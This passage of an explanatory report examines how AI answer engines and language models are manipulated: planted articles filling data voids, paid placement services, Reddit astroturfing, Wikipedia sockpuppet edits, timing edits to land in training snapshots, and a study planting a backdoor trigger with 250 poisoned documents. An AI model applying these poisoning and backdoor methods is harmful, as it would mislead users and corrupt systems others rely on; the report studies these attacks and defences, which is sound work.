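| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

Publishing more articles on a topic seems to help, with diminishing returns. But each row is a different topic, and topics vary a lot. In the replication, every topic had three posts, yet the number of answers citing them ranged from 0 to 122. Still, the odds of six unrelated topics falling in exact order of article count by chance are 1 in 720. The topics also went online at different times, however, and if those with more articles had longer to be indexed, that would also raise their counts.

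Even if the effect is real, more citations don't necessarily mean that more people see the claim. The team put five questions to ten engines, which makes 50 answers if it asked each question once. With a single article, the 24 citations must have been in 24 different answers. With 20 articles, ChatGPT, Qwen and Google AI cited none of them, so all 128 citations were in at most 35 answers. Twenty times as many articles therefore increased the number of answers citing the campaign by less than half. Most of the extra articles added links to answers that would probably have cited the campaign anyway. They could still make those answers state the claim more confidently, because language models tend to favour a claim that appears several times in their sources.

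### Deleted articles that engines still cited

The team left the first 27 articles online for 11 days, deleted them all and kept asking questions for four more days. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The engines stopped citing the articles about programmers immediately after the deletion, but Doubao continued to cite those about the concept through the last day. Yuanbao hadn't cited the keyboard in the first week but was one of the engines citing it after the articles were gone.

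This is probably because engines work from stored copies and update them at different rates. A moderator who removes a post within hours may prevent an engine from ever storing it, but a post removed after a week may keep appearing in answers for days. How many days is unknown, because the daily questions ended on the fifteenth day.

### Buying the service

Companies already sell this kind of publishing. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of generative engine optimisation or closely related services, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language market. Advertised entry prices ran from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The paper's table shows that all 13 offered to write or rewrite content and ten offered to monitor AI answers, though the paper's text gives slightly different counts. Six, all in the Chinese market, advertised posting across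 several platforms. The survey records what providers advertised, and their claims about clients and results may be exaggerated.

To see whether such a service works, the team posed as researchers who wanted publicity for a new paper on an imaging method, which they had made up. They paid $14 for the cheapest option, which covered one engine. Within 28 minutes the provider had put 13 posts on five platforms, four of which engines often cite. An hour later Doubao cited one of the posts, on Sohu, and repeated its markers.

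This success took little money and time, but it was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it can't show how often such services succeed. The provider used accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. The researchers suggest that a sudden change of subject, near-identical posts on several platforms and closely spaced posting times could help expose such campaigns.

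### One article on a personal website

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, succeeded without any popular platform. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place.

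Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. The Gemini app and AI Overviews took the text almost word for word from his site, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Claude didn't repeat the ranking. Gizmodo thought Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick the story up.

The false answers didn't last. When Gizmodo asked the question later, Google replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT produced a hypothetical ranking of famous reporters and, when pressed, described Germain's claim as misleading or humorous. By then he had published a BBC article explaining the trick, which gave the engines better evidence.

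A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, tried the same thing and failed. She published an article naming herself champion of a later contest in Paris, but the AI she asked still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributed this to his site, his BBC article and several blog posts, which had all repeated his claim, even if some called it false.

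### Why 40 posts failed and one succeeded

The results of Germain's single article and the 40 WordPress posts seem to contradict each other, since neither test used a popular platform. The most important difference is probably how much competition they faced. Hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, and Gizmodo found that Google's search-interest data was a flat line. The question was a data void, so an engine that looked for an answer had only one page to choose from. Futurism pointed out that the models' training data didn't cover the subject either. The WordPress posts were about real places that already had at least some coverage, and each post had a rival article on a stronger platform. Notopoulos also faced competition, because Germain had already filled the void.

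A week may also be too short for an engine to index a new site. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* describes how an experimenter named Burke built a website for an invented deodorant brand and left it alone. Three weeks later, ChatGPT recommended the brand first in all four answers to narrow questions about skin irritation. Liu and colleagues might have had better results with their 40 WordPress posts if they had also waited three weeks.

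A site's history probably matters too, though the evidence is less clear. Germain's website belonged to a working journalist and existed before the test. PPC Land's *Marketing agency proves AI responses can be manipulated through targeted content* reports that in a 2025 test, the British agency Reboot Online influenced ChatGPT and Perplexity within days using only ten expired domains with low authority scores. An expired domain is one that a previous owner has given up, so search engines may already have a record of it.

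For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the marketing software company Ahrefs, created a website with no history for a made-up luxury paperweight company. Google and Bing had indexed the site for a couple of weeks, but Gemini and Google's AI Mode often did not treat the company as real. He then published three conflicting false stories about it, on a new blog, Reddit and Medium, and posted denials on the company's own site. After that, Gemini and AI Mode treated the company as real and repeated the stories from Medium and Reddit. Gemini and Perplexity used planted details in 37% to 39% of their answers, while the two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%.

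Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* argues that an invented company has no real official website for an engine to trust, so the test measured what kind of content ranks well in AI search rather than whether AI can be fooled. That is a fair criticism of Ahrefs's headline claim, but what ranks well is the question here. A separate problem is that the posts on Medium and Reddit were also more detailed than the company's site, which left out production figures, so their advantage may have come from the details as well as the platform.

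Claude never used the paperweight company's website or the planted stories, and kept answering that the brand didn't exist. It also wasn't fooled by Germain's article, possibly because it didn't retrieve that either. Failing to retrieve such pages would protect users from false information but also keep them from learning about real new businesses.

The tests suggest that manipulation takes less effort when answer engines cite a few sites heavily, but that it doesn't depend on those sites. One article on an often-cited platform can achieve what takes 20 elsewhere, and can do so within days. If nobody else has written about the question, an article on an ordinary website may be enough. Protecting the most popular platforms would therefore leave these data voids open to manipulation.

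### From invented topics to contested ones

Researchers use invented topics to be sure where a claim came from. These topics also have little competition, and success rates fall quickly when there is more. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, about 5% of the week's answers on programmers cited a test article, and fewer than 1% repeated a marker. Burke's deodorant, which had won all four narrow questions, did not appear in the answers to any of 13 more general ones, such as requests for the best aluminium-free deodorant. Claude and Gemini never mentioned it.

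The same thing happened with an invented disease. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, published two Medium posts and two research reports about bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to blue light. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, however, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens, she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

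Political falsehoods that many people have already debunked seem harder still to spread through chatbots. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

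Some commercial results suggest the opposite. In August 2025 Lawrence Hitches, a search consultant in Australia, published a list of the best search agencies in Sydney that included his own website. Within two weeks AI tools were showing the site in answers to that question. He repeated the test with a list of landscapers in Melbourne, on a basic site built only for testing, and got almost the same result. Real businesses compete to appear in answers to both questions. Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions*, in which Hitches describes the tests, gives screenshots but not the number of answers he checked, so it is unclear how often the tests succeeded.

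Germain also found cases outside any experiment. According to Gizmodo, AI answers falsely described one brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold retirement accounts drew on press releases for the companies they ranked highly. These examples show that promotional text gets into answers on health and money, but not how often, since nobody counts the promotions that fail.

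The amount of competition seems to depend more on the question than on the subject. Thousands of pages recommend a best deodorant, but very few discuss irritation from one particular ingredient. A user who asks a broad question may still be exposed, because an engine may split it into several narrower searches, and one of those could find little competing material. The results for invented topics therefore probably apply better to narrow questions within contested subjects than to broad ones. None of these experiments tested this directly by planting the same claim and varying only how much existing material competed with it.

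### The ethics of live tests

A live test requires publishing false statements where strangers can read them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using a simulation, but a simulation like theirs can't show how soon an engine finds a new page, or whether it stops using a page's content after the page is deleted.

Liu and colleagues tried to limit the harm. They excluded health, finance, elections and public safety, deleted their own posts within four weeks of the end of each experiment, and reported their findings to the companies behind all ten engines. Six of the ten acknowledged the report.

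Some risks remained. The team's rules for the travel articles prohibited safety claims, yet the planted details about real destinations included petroleum pollution above a health threshold and a risk of toxic gas. A traveller or a restaurant owner there could reasonably object. The articles on programmers gave a made-up statistic about how much of their work AI already does, which might worry a student choosing a career. The team also couldn't delete the 13 posts it had bought and could only ask for their removal, because they were on the provider's accounts.

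The invented disease is a harder case because people act on medical advice. Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted physicians and patients first and filled the reports with warnings. One stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. These warnings could only protect readers who opened the reports. Other researchers cited the work, and a peer-reviewed journal described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The preprint server has since taken both reports down, but by then the disease had also appeared in the journal, which she did not control.

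## Paid promotion on Reddit and the platform's response

Companies pay agencies to post about them on Reddit in the hope that answer engines will repeat the posts. Moderators complain about the practice and agencies advertise it openly, but there is much less evidence that it works. A fully documented case would show that someone planted a post for a client, that an engine cited or repeated it, and that the answer misled a user. The best-known case on Reddit shows only the first of these, and the evidence is largely the word of moderators.

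### The r/biohackers case

The subreddit r/biohackers is for people interested in supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. In late May 2026, its moderators stopped members from creating posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to PPC Land (2026), members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads.

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. US regulators have approved some as medicines, including insulin. People also take peptides to build muscle, regrow hair or slow ageing, and researchers have tested some of these only in animals.

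The moderators were responding partly to a surge of interest in peptides and to the AI-generated material filling the forum. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June that the moderators also complained that companies were "using us for AEO", or answer engine optimisation.

One moderator was fairly relaxed about brands recommending their products in comments, since marketers have always done that. The moderator objected mainly to threads that an agency had staged from the start. In these threads, someone asks a broad question, genuine members reply because they have opinions on it, and the agency slips its client's brand into the discussion. The moderator believed the genuine replies made AI engines more likely to use the thread.

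The moderator later gave 404 Media an example. A member had asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app for people who take peptides. After others replied, the member added a link to the app. The moderator eventually deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had started it and used bots for some of the comments.

Moderators who read a forum every day are well placed to notice a change in what people post there, but they were inferring who had paid for the posts. An enthusiastic customer could also have linked to the app. PPC Land's detailed account includes no AI answer that cites a planted post and identifies no user who bought something because of one. The moderators' concern is still plausible, because an invented compound got into 10% of reports in the simulated supplement test. They worry most about physical harm, particularly to teenagers who ask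 about compounds that might make them taller.

### Agencies that sell placement

Paid promotion on Reddit is older than answer engines. In 2017, a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up the site, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). In 2024, 404 Media described software that looked for suitable posts and replied to them for clients. Such services mostly aimed to raise their clients in Google's results.

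Newer services promise a place in AI answers. One company's homepage, quoted by PPC Land, offers "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts". Wilkins's *Horrendous New Startup Uses AI Agents to Flood Reddit With Posts* describes another startup whose founder publicly demonstrated the same idea. These advertisements are good evidence that the service is for sale, but not that it works.

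Promotion on Reddit has become harder to spot because marketers now aim to influence answer engines. Pixel Envy's *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots*, a commentary on Mia Sato's reporting for The Verge, explains that marketers used to need links to a client's website. Moderators could look for those links, but a post written for an answer engine only has to mention the brand favourably.

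The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, has the most direct account from a seller. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM tries to get clients into AI answers, said that ChatGPT had cited some of its Reddit posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of those same posts. Her claim about ChatGPT is advertising, since she sells the service and didn't say how many posts failed. Her account of the removals is more believable because it makes the service less attractive.

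Ahmed added that creating their own subreddits had helped some customers in niche industries get into AI answers. Whoever creates a subreddit becomes its moderator, so the person promoting a product also decides which posts to delete, and Reddit's central systems are the only outside check. But a new subreddit may have few readers, and an engine may never retrieve it.

Other forums have reported similar pressure. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that moderators of a business software subreddit banned promotional posts in June after marketing campaigns flooded it. The moderators of r/jewelry warned members to watch for disguised marketing after a retailer advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager". The software ban is reasonable evidence of heavy promotion. The job advertisement isn't evidence of planted posts, because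 the manager might post openly under the company's name. Neither case includes evidence about what an AI engine cited.

Brands are also trying to build a presence on LinkedIn and Quora, according to The New York Times' *Why AI chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo*. Much of this may be open marketing. After Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell in August 2026, the public relations executive Steve Rubel told Axios that brands needed to be on many channels because some would rise and others fall. If marketers follow this advice, moderators on more sites will face the problems Reddit has now.

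### China's consumer-rights broadcast

On 15 March 2026 China's state broadcaster covered the same business in its annual consumer-rights gala. Its English-language channel, CGTN (2026), reported that some companies influence AI recommendations by publishing many promotional articles on major platforms.

As a demonstration, an industry insider made up a smartwatch called the Apollo-9. He used software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, according to China Media Project (2026). He generated more than ten fake articles about the watch and its impossible features (Caixin Global, 2026). Within days, two AI models ranked the watch highly.

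Chinese media call this "AI poisoning". China Media Project associates the term with hidden instructions to an AI model (prompt injection), but the demonstration worked by flooding the web with false articles, a form of planted evidence.

Unlike the r/biohackers case, the broadcast links planted articles to AI recommendations. But nobody could buy the watch, so the test misled no customers. It was also a single staged success, like the $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues, and can't show how often paying clients get results. One provider's general manager told reporters that his company had been among the first in the business, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026). Providers also said they could get clients' products ranked prominently for a fee, but this too is a sales claim.

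The broadcast attracted official attention. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported warnings from Chinese regulators and outside experts. By August, Caixin Global was describing a growing risk that manipulated answers would mislead investors.

Some Chinese companies are better placed than OpenAI to act on such warnings. Baidu, for example, owns both the engine Wenxin and the publishing platform that Wenxin cites most. It could both delete a false article and remove it from the engine's index. OpenAI can stop citing a Reddit post, but it can't delete the post or ban the account behind it.

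### Moderation as part of the answer engine

When an engine draws on Reddit, its answers depend on what Reddit's staff, software and volunteers have already removed. Automated systems check new accounts, sometimes before they post, and look for coordinated behaviour. Reddit's safety staff also review content, and volunteer moderators enforce each subreddit's rules with some automated tools from Reddit. These moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals between July and December 2025, according to figures Reddit gave Bloomberg.

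Speed matters as well as volume. Suppose a campaign publishes $\lambda$ posts a day, moderators delete each one after $T$ days, and an engine takes $d$ days to find a new post. The average number of posts that are both online and known to the engine is

$$N = \lambda \max(0, T - d).$$

If a campaign publishes one post a day, the engine takes two days to find each post, and moderators delete it after five, the engine can draw on three planted posts at any time. Deleting posts after three days instead, 40% sooner, cuts that number by two thirds, to one. If moderators delete posts within two days, the engine finds none, however many the campaign publishes.

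This helps to explain the strategy Ahmed described of posting continually so that new material replaces whatever Reddit removes. The strategy works only if some posts last long enough for an engine to find them. How long a post lasts and how long an engine takes to find it both vary, and an engine may keep using a stored copy after the post is deleted, as Doubao did in Liu and colleagues' tests. Reddit's headline figures cover how much it removes but not how quickly, so outsiders can't estimate $T$.

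### Why honest and paid recommendations look alike

A planted recommendation can be a single sentence about a restaurant, much like those genuine users often write. Zhang, of the Cornell team, told 404 Media that the text of a comment is often not enough to distinguish planted recommendations from genuine ones. Moderators can't reasonably ban restaurant recommendations because a language model might read them.

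Examining the accounts that posted the comments may not be enough to identify paid promotion either. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, compared with the 7.9% he would expect by chance. For one brand, their share was 31%, compared with an expected 8%.

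The accounts could belong to skilled promoters or to people who really like one brand of knife. When Vijeh examined their full histories, they were about four and a half years old and covered 66 subreddits, much like the accounts in a comparison group. He concluded that his data showed concentration but couldn't show who had paid for it.

Even a fairly accurate moderator will make many mistakes if paid comments are rare. Let $p$ be the fraction of recommendations that are paid, $s$ the fraction of paid ones that a moderator removes, and $f$ the fraction of honest ones that the moderator removes by mistake. The fraction of removed comments that were paid is

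$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

An r/biohackers moderator called the risk of over-moderation "very real", and an example with invented numbers shows why, though nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are paid, and that a moderator removes 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the moderator removes 16 paid comments and 49 honest ones, so about three quarters of the removed comments are honest.

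### Reddit's countermeasures

Reddit published several figures about its defences in 2026. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave the figures on votes and views in a June post, which PPC Land (2026) reported. The count of spam posts and comments comes from the announcement that Bloomberg covered in July.

| Reddit's action | Amount per day | Period or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Catching spam posts and comments | 25,000 | January–March 2026 |
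| Preventing views of spam | Up to 23 million | June 2026 |
| Revoking inauthentic votes | Nearly 2 million | June 2026 |
| Removing automated accounts | About 100,000 | Spring 2026 |

None of these figures measures how much spam Reddit missed. The company attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools rather than to more spam. It also said that users saw 20% less spam. Bloomberg reported this as a drop from the same quarter a year earlier, while *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) reported it as a drop from the previous three months.

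Reddit has a commercial interest in these figures. According to Novaknown, advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the latest quarter, and advertisers pay partly for the assurance that its users are real. This gives Reddit a good reason to remove spam, but also to present its efforts favourably. The number of people who would have seen a post on Reddit is also a poor measure of its effect on AI answers, because an engine can take a claim from a comment that hardly anyone has read and repeat it to thousands of people.

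Two older cases give a better idea of what Reddit misses, because the total number of accounts is known. In 2018 Reddit investigated accounts it linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed propaganda operation. Reddit said its routine moderation had already removed 145 (51%) of the 282 accounts that had earned any karma, Reddit's score for well-received contributions.

The other case is an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, who secretly used AI personas to argue with members of a debate forum. The researchers said that 21 of their 34 accounts (62%) received shadow bans within two weeks, which hid their posts from other members, although Novaknown presents the case as a complete failure of detection. The team still posted 1,783 comments over about four months, or around 15 a day on a forum with about 7,000 daily posts, and the people who argued with the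 bots reportedly didn't notice they were bots.

Neither case involved advertising, and Reddit's tools have changed since. Still, the two cases suggest that Reddit can catch more than half of the accounts in an operation without stopping it.

Fake votes also remain cheap. On 2 November 2026, according to Novaknown, one website was selling Reddit upvotes for two cents each and another was selling new accounts for about nine cents each. Novaknown estimates that 40 cents' worth of votes would lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate assumes that Reddit wouldn't revoke the votes and that engines choose posts because of their votes. The glue joke had only eight upvotes, so votes may matter less than Novaknown supposes. But the low prices suggest that Reddit hasn't made fake votes scarce.

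PPC Land (2026) reported that in March 2026 Huffman announced labels for permitted automated accounts and human verification for suspicious ones. The labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Huffman said verification is for "rare" cases in which an account seems "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Account holders can then verify that they are human with methods such as a passkey or Face ID.

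Verification should make it harder to run thousands of unattended bots, but it does little against astroturfing by people, because someone who takes money to praise a product can pass the check honestly. Novaknown points out that Reddit also lets people use AI to write their posts, so the Zurich accounts would probably have passed too. Reddit could require everyone who comments to be verified. Zhang's co-author Triedman mentioned biometric checks as a possibility, but he wasn't advocating them and said such measures become increasingly disruptive.

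Another change by Reddit has made moderation harder. Since 2025, users have been able to hide their posting histories, which protects people who discuss private matters. Moderators had used those histories to spot coordinated accounts, and they soon saw bot farms hiding theirs. Reddit's own software can still read hidden histories, but volunteer moderators have less evidence when they check a suspicious comment.

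A Reddit spokesperson also told 404 Media that these campaigns can have "unintended and opposite effects", particularly when users can tell that the content isn't authentic. This is likely true of clumsy campaigns, since users may reply with complaints that an engine could also retrieve. The argument applies less to a short, believable recommendation that nobody recognises as an advertisement. Complaints can also give a false claim more coverage, as happened when other sites wrote about Germain's hot-dog ranking.

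### The cost to moderators and members

Volunteer moderators do much of the work of keeping Reddit usable as a source for AI engines. They are unpaid, although Google and OpenAI have content deals with Reddit. One r/biohackers moderator said finding planted posts had largely become "pattern recognition". That skill comes from long experience of one community, so a new volunteer can't quickly replace a moderator who quits. Zhang thinks the AI companies should take more responsibility because embarrassing answers damage their interests, though he sees no easy fix.

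Restricting a subject saves moderators time but makes the forum less useful to honest members. Someone with an unexpected reaction to a peptide can no longer start a thread with a clear title that others might find months later. Their question goes into a weekly thread with many others, as do warnings about unsafe products.

The new rule could make AI answers either more or less vulnerable to planted text. It doesn't remove old threads, which engines may already have indexed. If members start fewer new threads, any planted ones among the old will have less competition. But a weekly thread gives moderators fewer places to watch and surrounds each planted comment with other people's views. In the Cornell simulation, agents repeated planted text less often when they read full threads rather than short extracts. For the same reason, engines might also overlook an honest warning in a crowded weekly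 thread.

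## Edit campaigns on Wikipedia and the path into training data

A Wikipedia editor can rewrite the main text of an article or delete part of it, whereas someone promoting a product on Reddit can usually only add to what other people have written. An answer engine that retrieves the edited article gets the new version, with no replies underneath to contradict it. A filter that looks for suspicious claims can't catch the removal of criticism, because a deletion leaves no claim to flag.

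Wikipedia also has safeguards that most forums lack. It keeps a public record of every edit, so anyone can compare versions and restore an old one. Its rules require a published source for claims that readers might dispute, and paid editors must disclose who pays them. Volunteers investigate suspected sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person or group runs while posing as several people. Because the edit history is public, journalists can often see exactly what a campaign changed and how long the change lasted.

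### Edits commissioned through a London agency

In January, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), a British newsroom, reported that the public relations firm Portland Communications had arranged secret edits to Wikipedia for its clients. Portland had been caught doing this before, so this time it hired a middleman. The edits obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau's questions. In a later newsletter, *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, the Bureau named the clients as the state of Qatar, a factional Libyan government and a billion-dollar philanthropy project.

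The philanthropy project was AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which the Gates Foundation backs. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* describes the edits. The Bureau's reporter, Claire Wilmot, had identified a network of 26 sockpuppets linked to Web3 Consulting, the firm Portland outsourced the work to. In 2020 and 2021, accounts from this network removed a whole section of evaluations and critiques from AGRA's article. They also changed the stated deadlines for its targets and replaced critical material with promotional language or AGRA's own publications.

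One deleted reference was a 2020 paper by Timothy Wise, a researcher at Tufts University, who found that AGRA had failed to meet its goals for hunger and farm productivity. Wise later wrote about the edits in The Elephant's *AGRA exposed for censoring criticism of its green revolution* (2026). He and U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group he has written for, both criticize AGRA. But Wikipedia's edit history is public, so readers can check the deletions without relying on either of them.

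AGRA confirmed that it had hired Portland but said it had no knowledge of Web3 Consulting. The Gates Foundation told Wise that it "was not involved in any effort to edit Wikipedia pages related to AGRA". The evidence connects the edits to a subcontractor but doesn't establish that AGRA or the foundation asked for them.

Wikipedia banned the 26 accounts on suspicion of paid editing, but its editors restored the deleted research only after Wilmot's investigation appeared. The changes had lasted more than four years. Banning an account doesn't undo its edits, which someone still has to review one by one. The ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and accuses Wikipedia of bias, makes the same complaint about other banned editors in *Damage Done* (2026).

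According to the Bureau's newsletter, professionals prefer small, incremental changes because these tend to last longer. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, agrees, saying in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) that small edits make a story credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable". The history of AGRA's article supports this only partly. In July 2021, an unidentified editor deleted a long section of critiques, and other editors restored it the same day. But the sockpuppets had also removed an entire section, which stayed deleted. Chance probably matters as well as size, since a change survives only if nobody who cares about the subject happens to be watching.

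### Edits before the 2026 midterm elections

*Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a more recent, shorter campaign, in which nine accounts made 163 edits to pages tied to competitive races in the ten weeks before the US midterms. Most of them targeted candidates in five Republican-held districts that the Democrats hoped to win.

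On 21 September, an account called 4hgoat rewrote Wikipedia's description of the political positions of Amish Shah, a Democratic candidate in Arizona. It deleted a description of him as a moderate and added references to his past support for Medicare for All (a public health insurance plan) and to a panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America. A week later, it added that Shah's opponents had described him as a socialist. An administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. By then the page had about 10,800 views.

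The new text matched Republican attacks on Shah, though this doesn't show who ran the accounts. This kind of manipulation is also hard for a fact-checking system to catch. Opponents had called Shah a socialist, so an answer engine could verify the sentence and still give a slanted picture of him.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale before the 2020 election in British Columbia. Stanford University's *Inauthentic Editing* studied the Wikipedia pages of two party leaders and found that partisans had made one page more flattering and the other more negative. Most of those edits came from unregistered users or accounts with no earlier contributions.

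### Links to the Pravda network

A campaign can also reach Wikipedia through the sources its articles cite. The Pravda network consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, much of it machine-translated. DFRLab, which investigates online influence campaigns, and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to these websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages.

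| Wikipedia edition | Links to Pravda sites | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 922 | 48% |
| Ukrainian | 580 | 30% |
| English | 133 | 7% |
| All others | 272 | 14% |

The English total is tiny for an edition with about seven million articles. The count also doesn't show that the network's operators placed the links. Many of the Ukrainian articles with Pravda links documented Russian military losses, an odd subject for a pro-Kremlin campaign to promote. Some editors may have searched for local news about the war and found a Pravda site that had copied the stories. DFRLab suggests a more deliberate effort, citing bursts of activity and similar biographies in several languages, but news events could produce both.

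DFRLab also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about content from these sites, and none warned users about the network. The test didn't trace any answer to a Wikipedia page.

The evidence from Portland, the midterms and the Pravda links covers only changes to pages. Showing that an engine's answers also changed would require asking it the same questions before and after an edit, or finding an answer that repeated the altered wording while the edit was live. No one appears to have done either for any of these cases. An effect on answers is plausible because Wikipedia was the site ChatGPT cited most in Liu and colleagues' sample, and Shah's altered page stayed online longer than most engines in their live tests took to find a new post.

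### How an edit can outlast its reversal

Training data can preserve an edit long after live retrieval has stopped returning it. Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots, each a copy of all its articles at roughly one time, and developers download these instead of collecting the live pages. If an edit is online when its article is copied, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it a minute later.

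Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied whether someone could exploit this deliberately. At the time, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a predictable order. A vandal who knew roughly when an article would be copied could edit it shortly beforehand, leaving volunteers little time to undo the edit.

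The researchers examined 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, without editing any articles themselves, and found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that well-timed changes could have got into 6.5% of articles in a snapshot. The estimate was cautious in allowing for the snapshot reaching an article at the earliest or latest plausible time. But it ignored limits on how fast one person can edit, and the bans Wikipedia would surely impose on anyone who tried this on thousands of articles.

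Precise timing is useful mainly for obvious vandalism. Suppose snapshots are $D$ days apart and an edit stays online for $T$ days. If the edit begins at a random time, the chance that it gets into at least one snapshot is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{T}{D}\right).$$

With snapshots 15 days apart, an edit made without knowing the schedule has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in one if it lasts an hour, and is certain to appear if it lasts 15 days. On the 2022 schedule, the snapshot of 1 October would have included some version of the rewrite of Shah's page. The changes to AGRA's article would have appeared in about 100 snapshots.

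Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia could take its snapshots in a random order, or hold back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to reverse the bad ones. Either defence would work against vandalism that lasts for minutes or hours, but a delay of a few days wouldn't have removed the AGRA edits.

Developers who train on a snapshot often give Wikipedia extra weight because they consider it good text. According to DFRLab, Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens (word pieces) in the data for OpenAI's GPT-3, or 0.6%. But it made up 3% of the training mix, so sentences from Wikipedia came up in training about five times as often as Wikipedia's share of the data would suggest.

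A correction on Wikipedia can reach the next model if the developer trains it on a newer snapshot of the site. Until then, an engine that searches may retrieve the corrected article, so the old version matters most when the engine answers without searching.

Image datasets have a related weakness. Many are lists of web addresses, so each developer downloads the images separately. If a domain on a list expires, anyone can buy it and supply different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

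### Backdoors and beliefs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one kind of attack needs nearly the same number of planted documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers used to think in percentages of the training data, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

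The attack was a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would output gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They measured the result with perplexity, which indicates how hard a text is to predict. If $p_i$ is the probability a model gives to token $i$ after reading the earlier ones, the perplexity of a text with $N$ tokens is

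$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers considered an increase of 50 enough for a reader to notice. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

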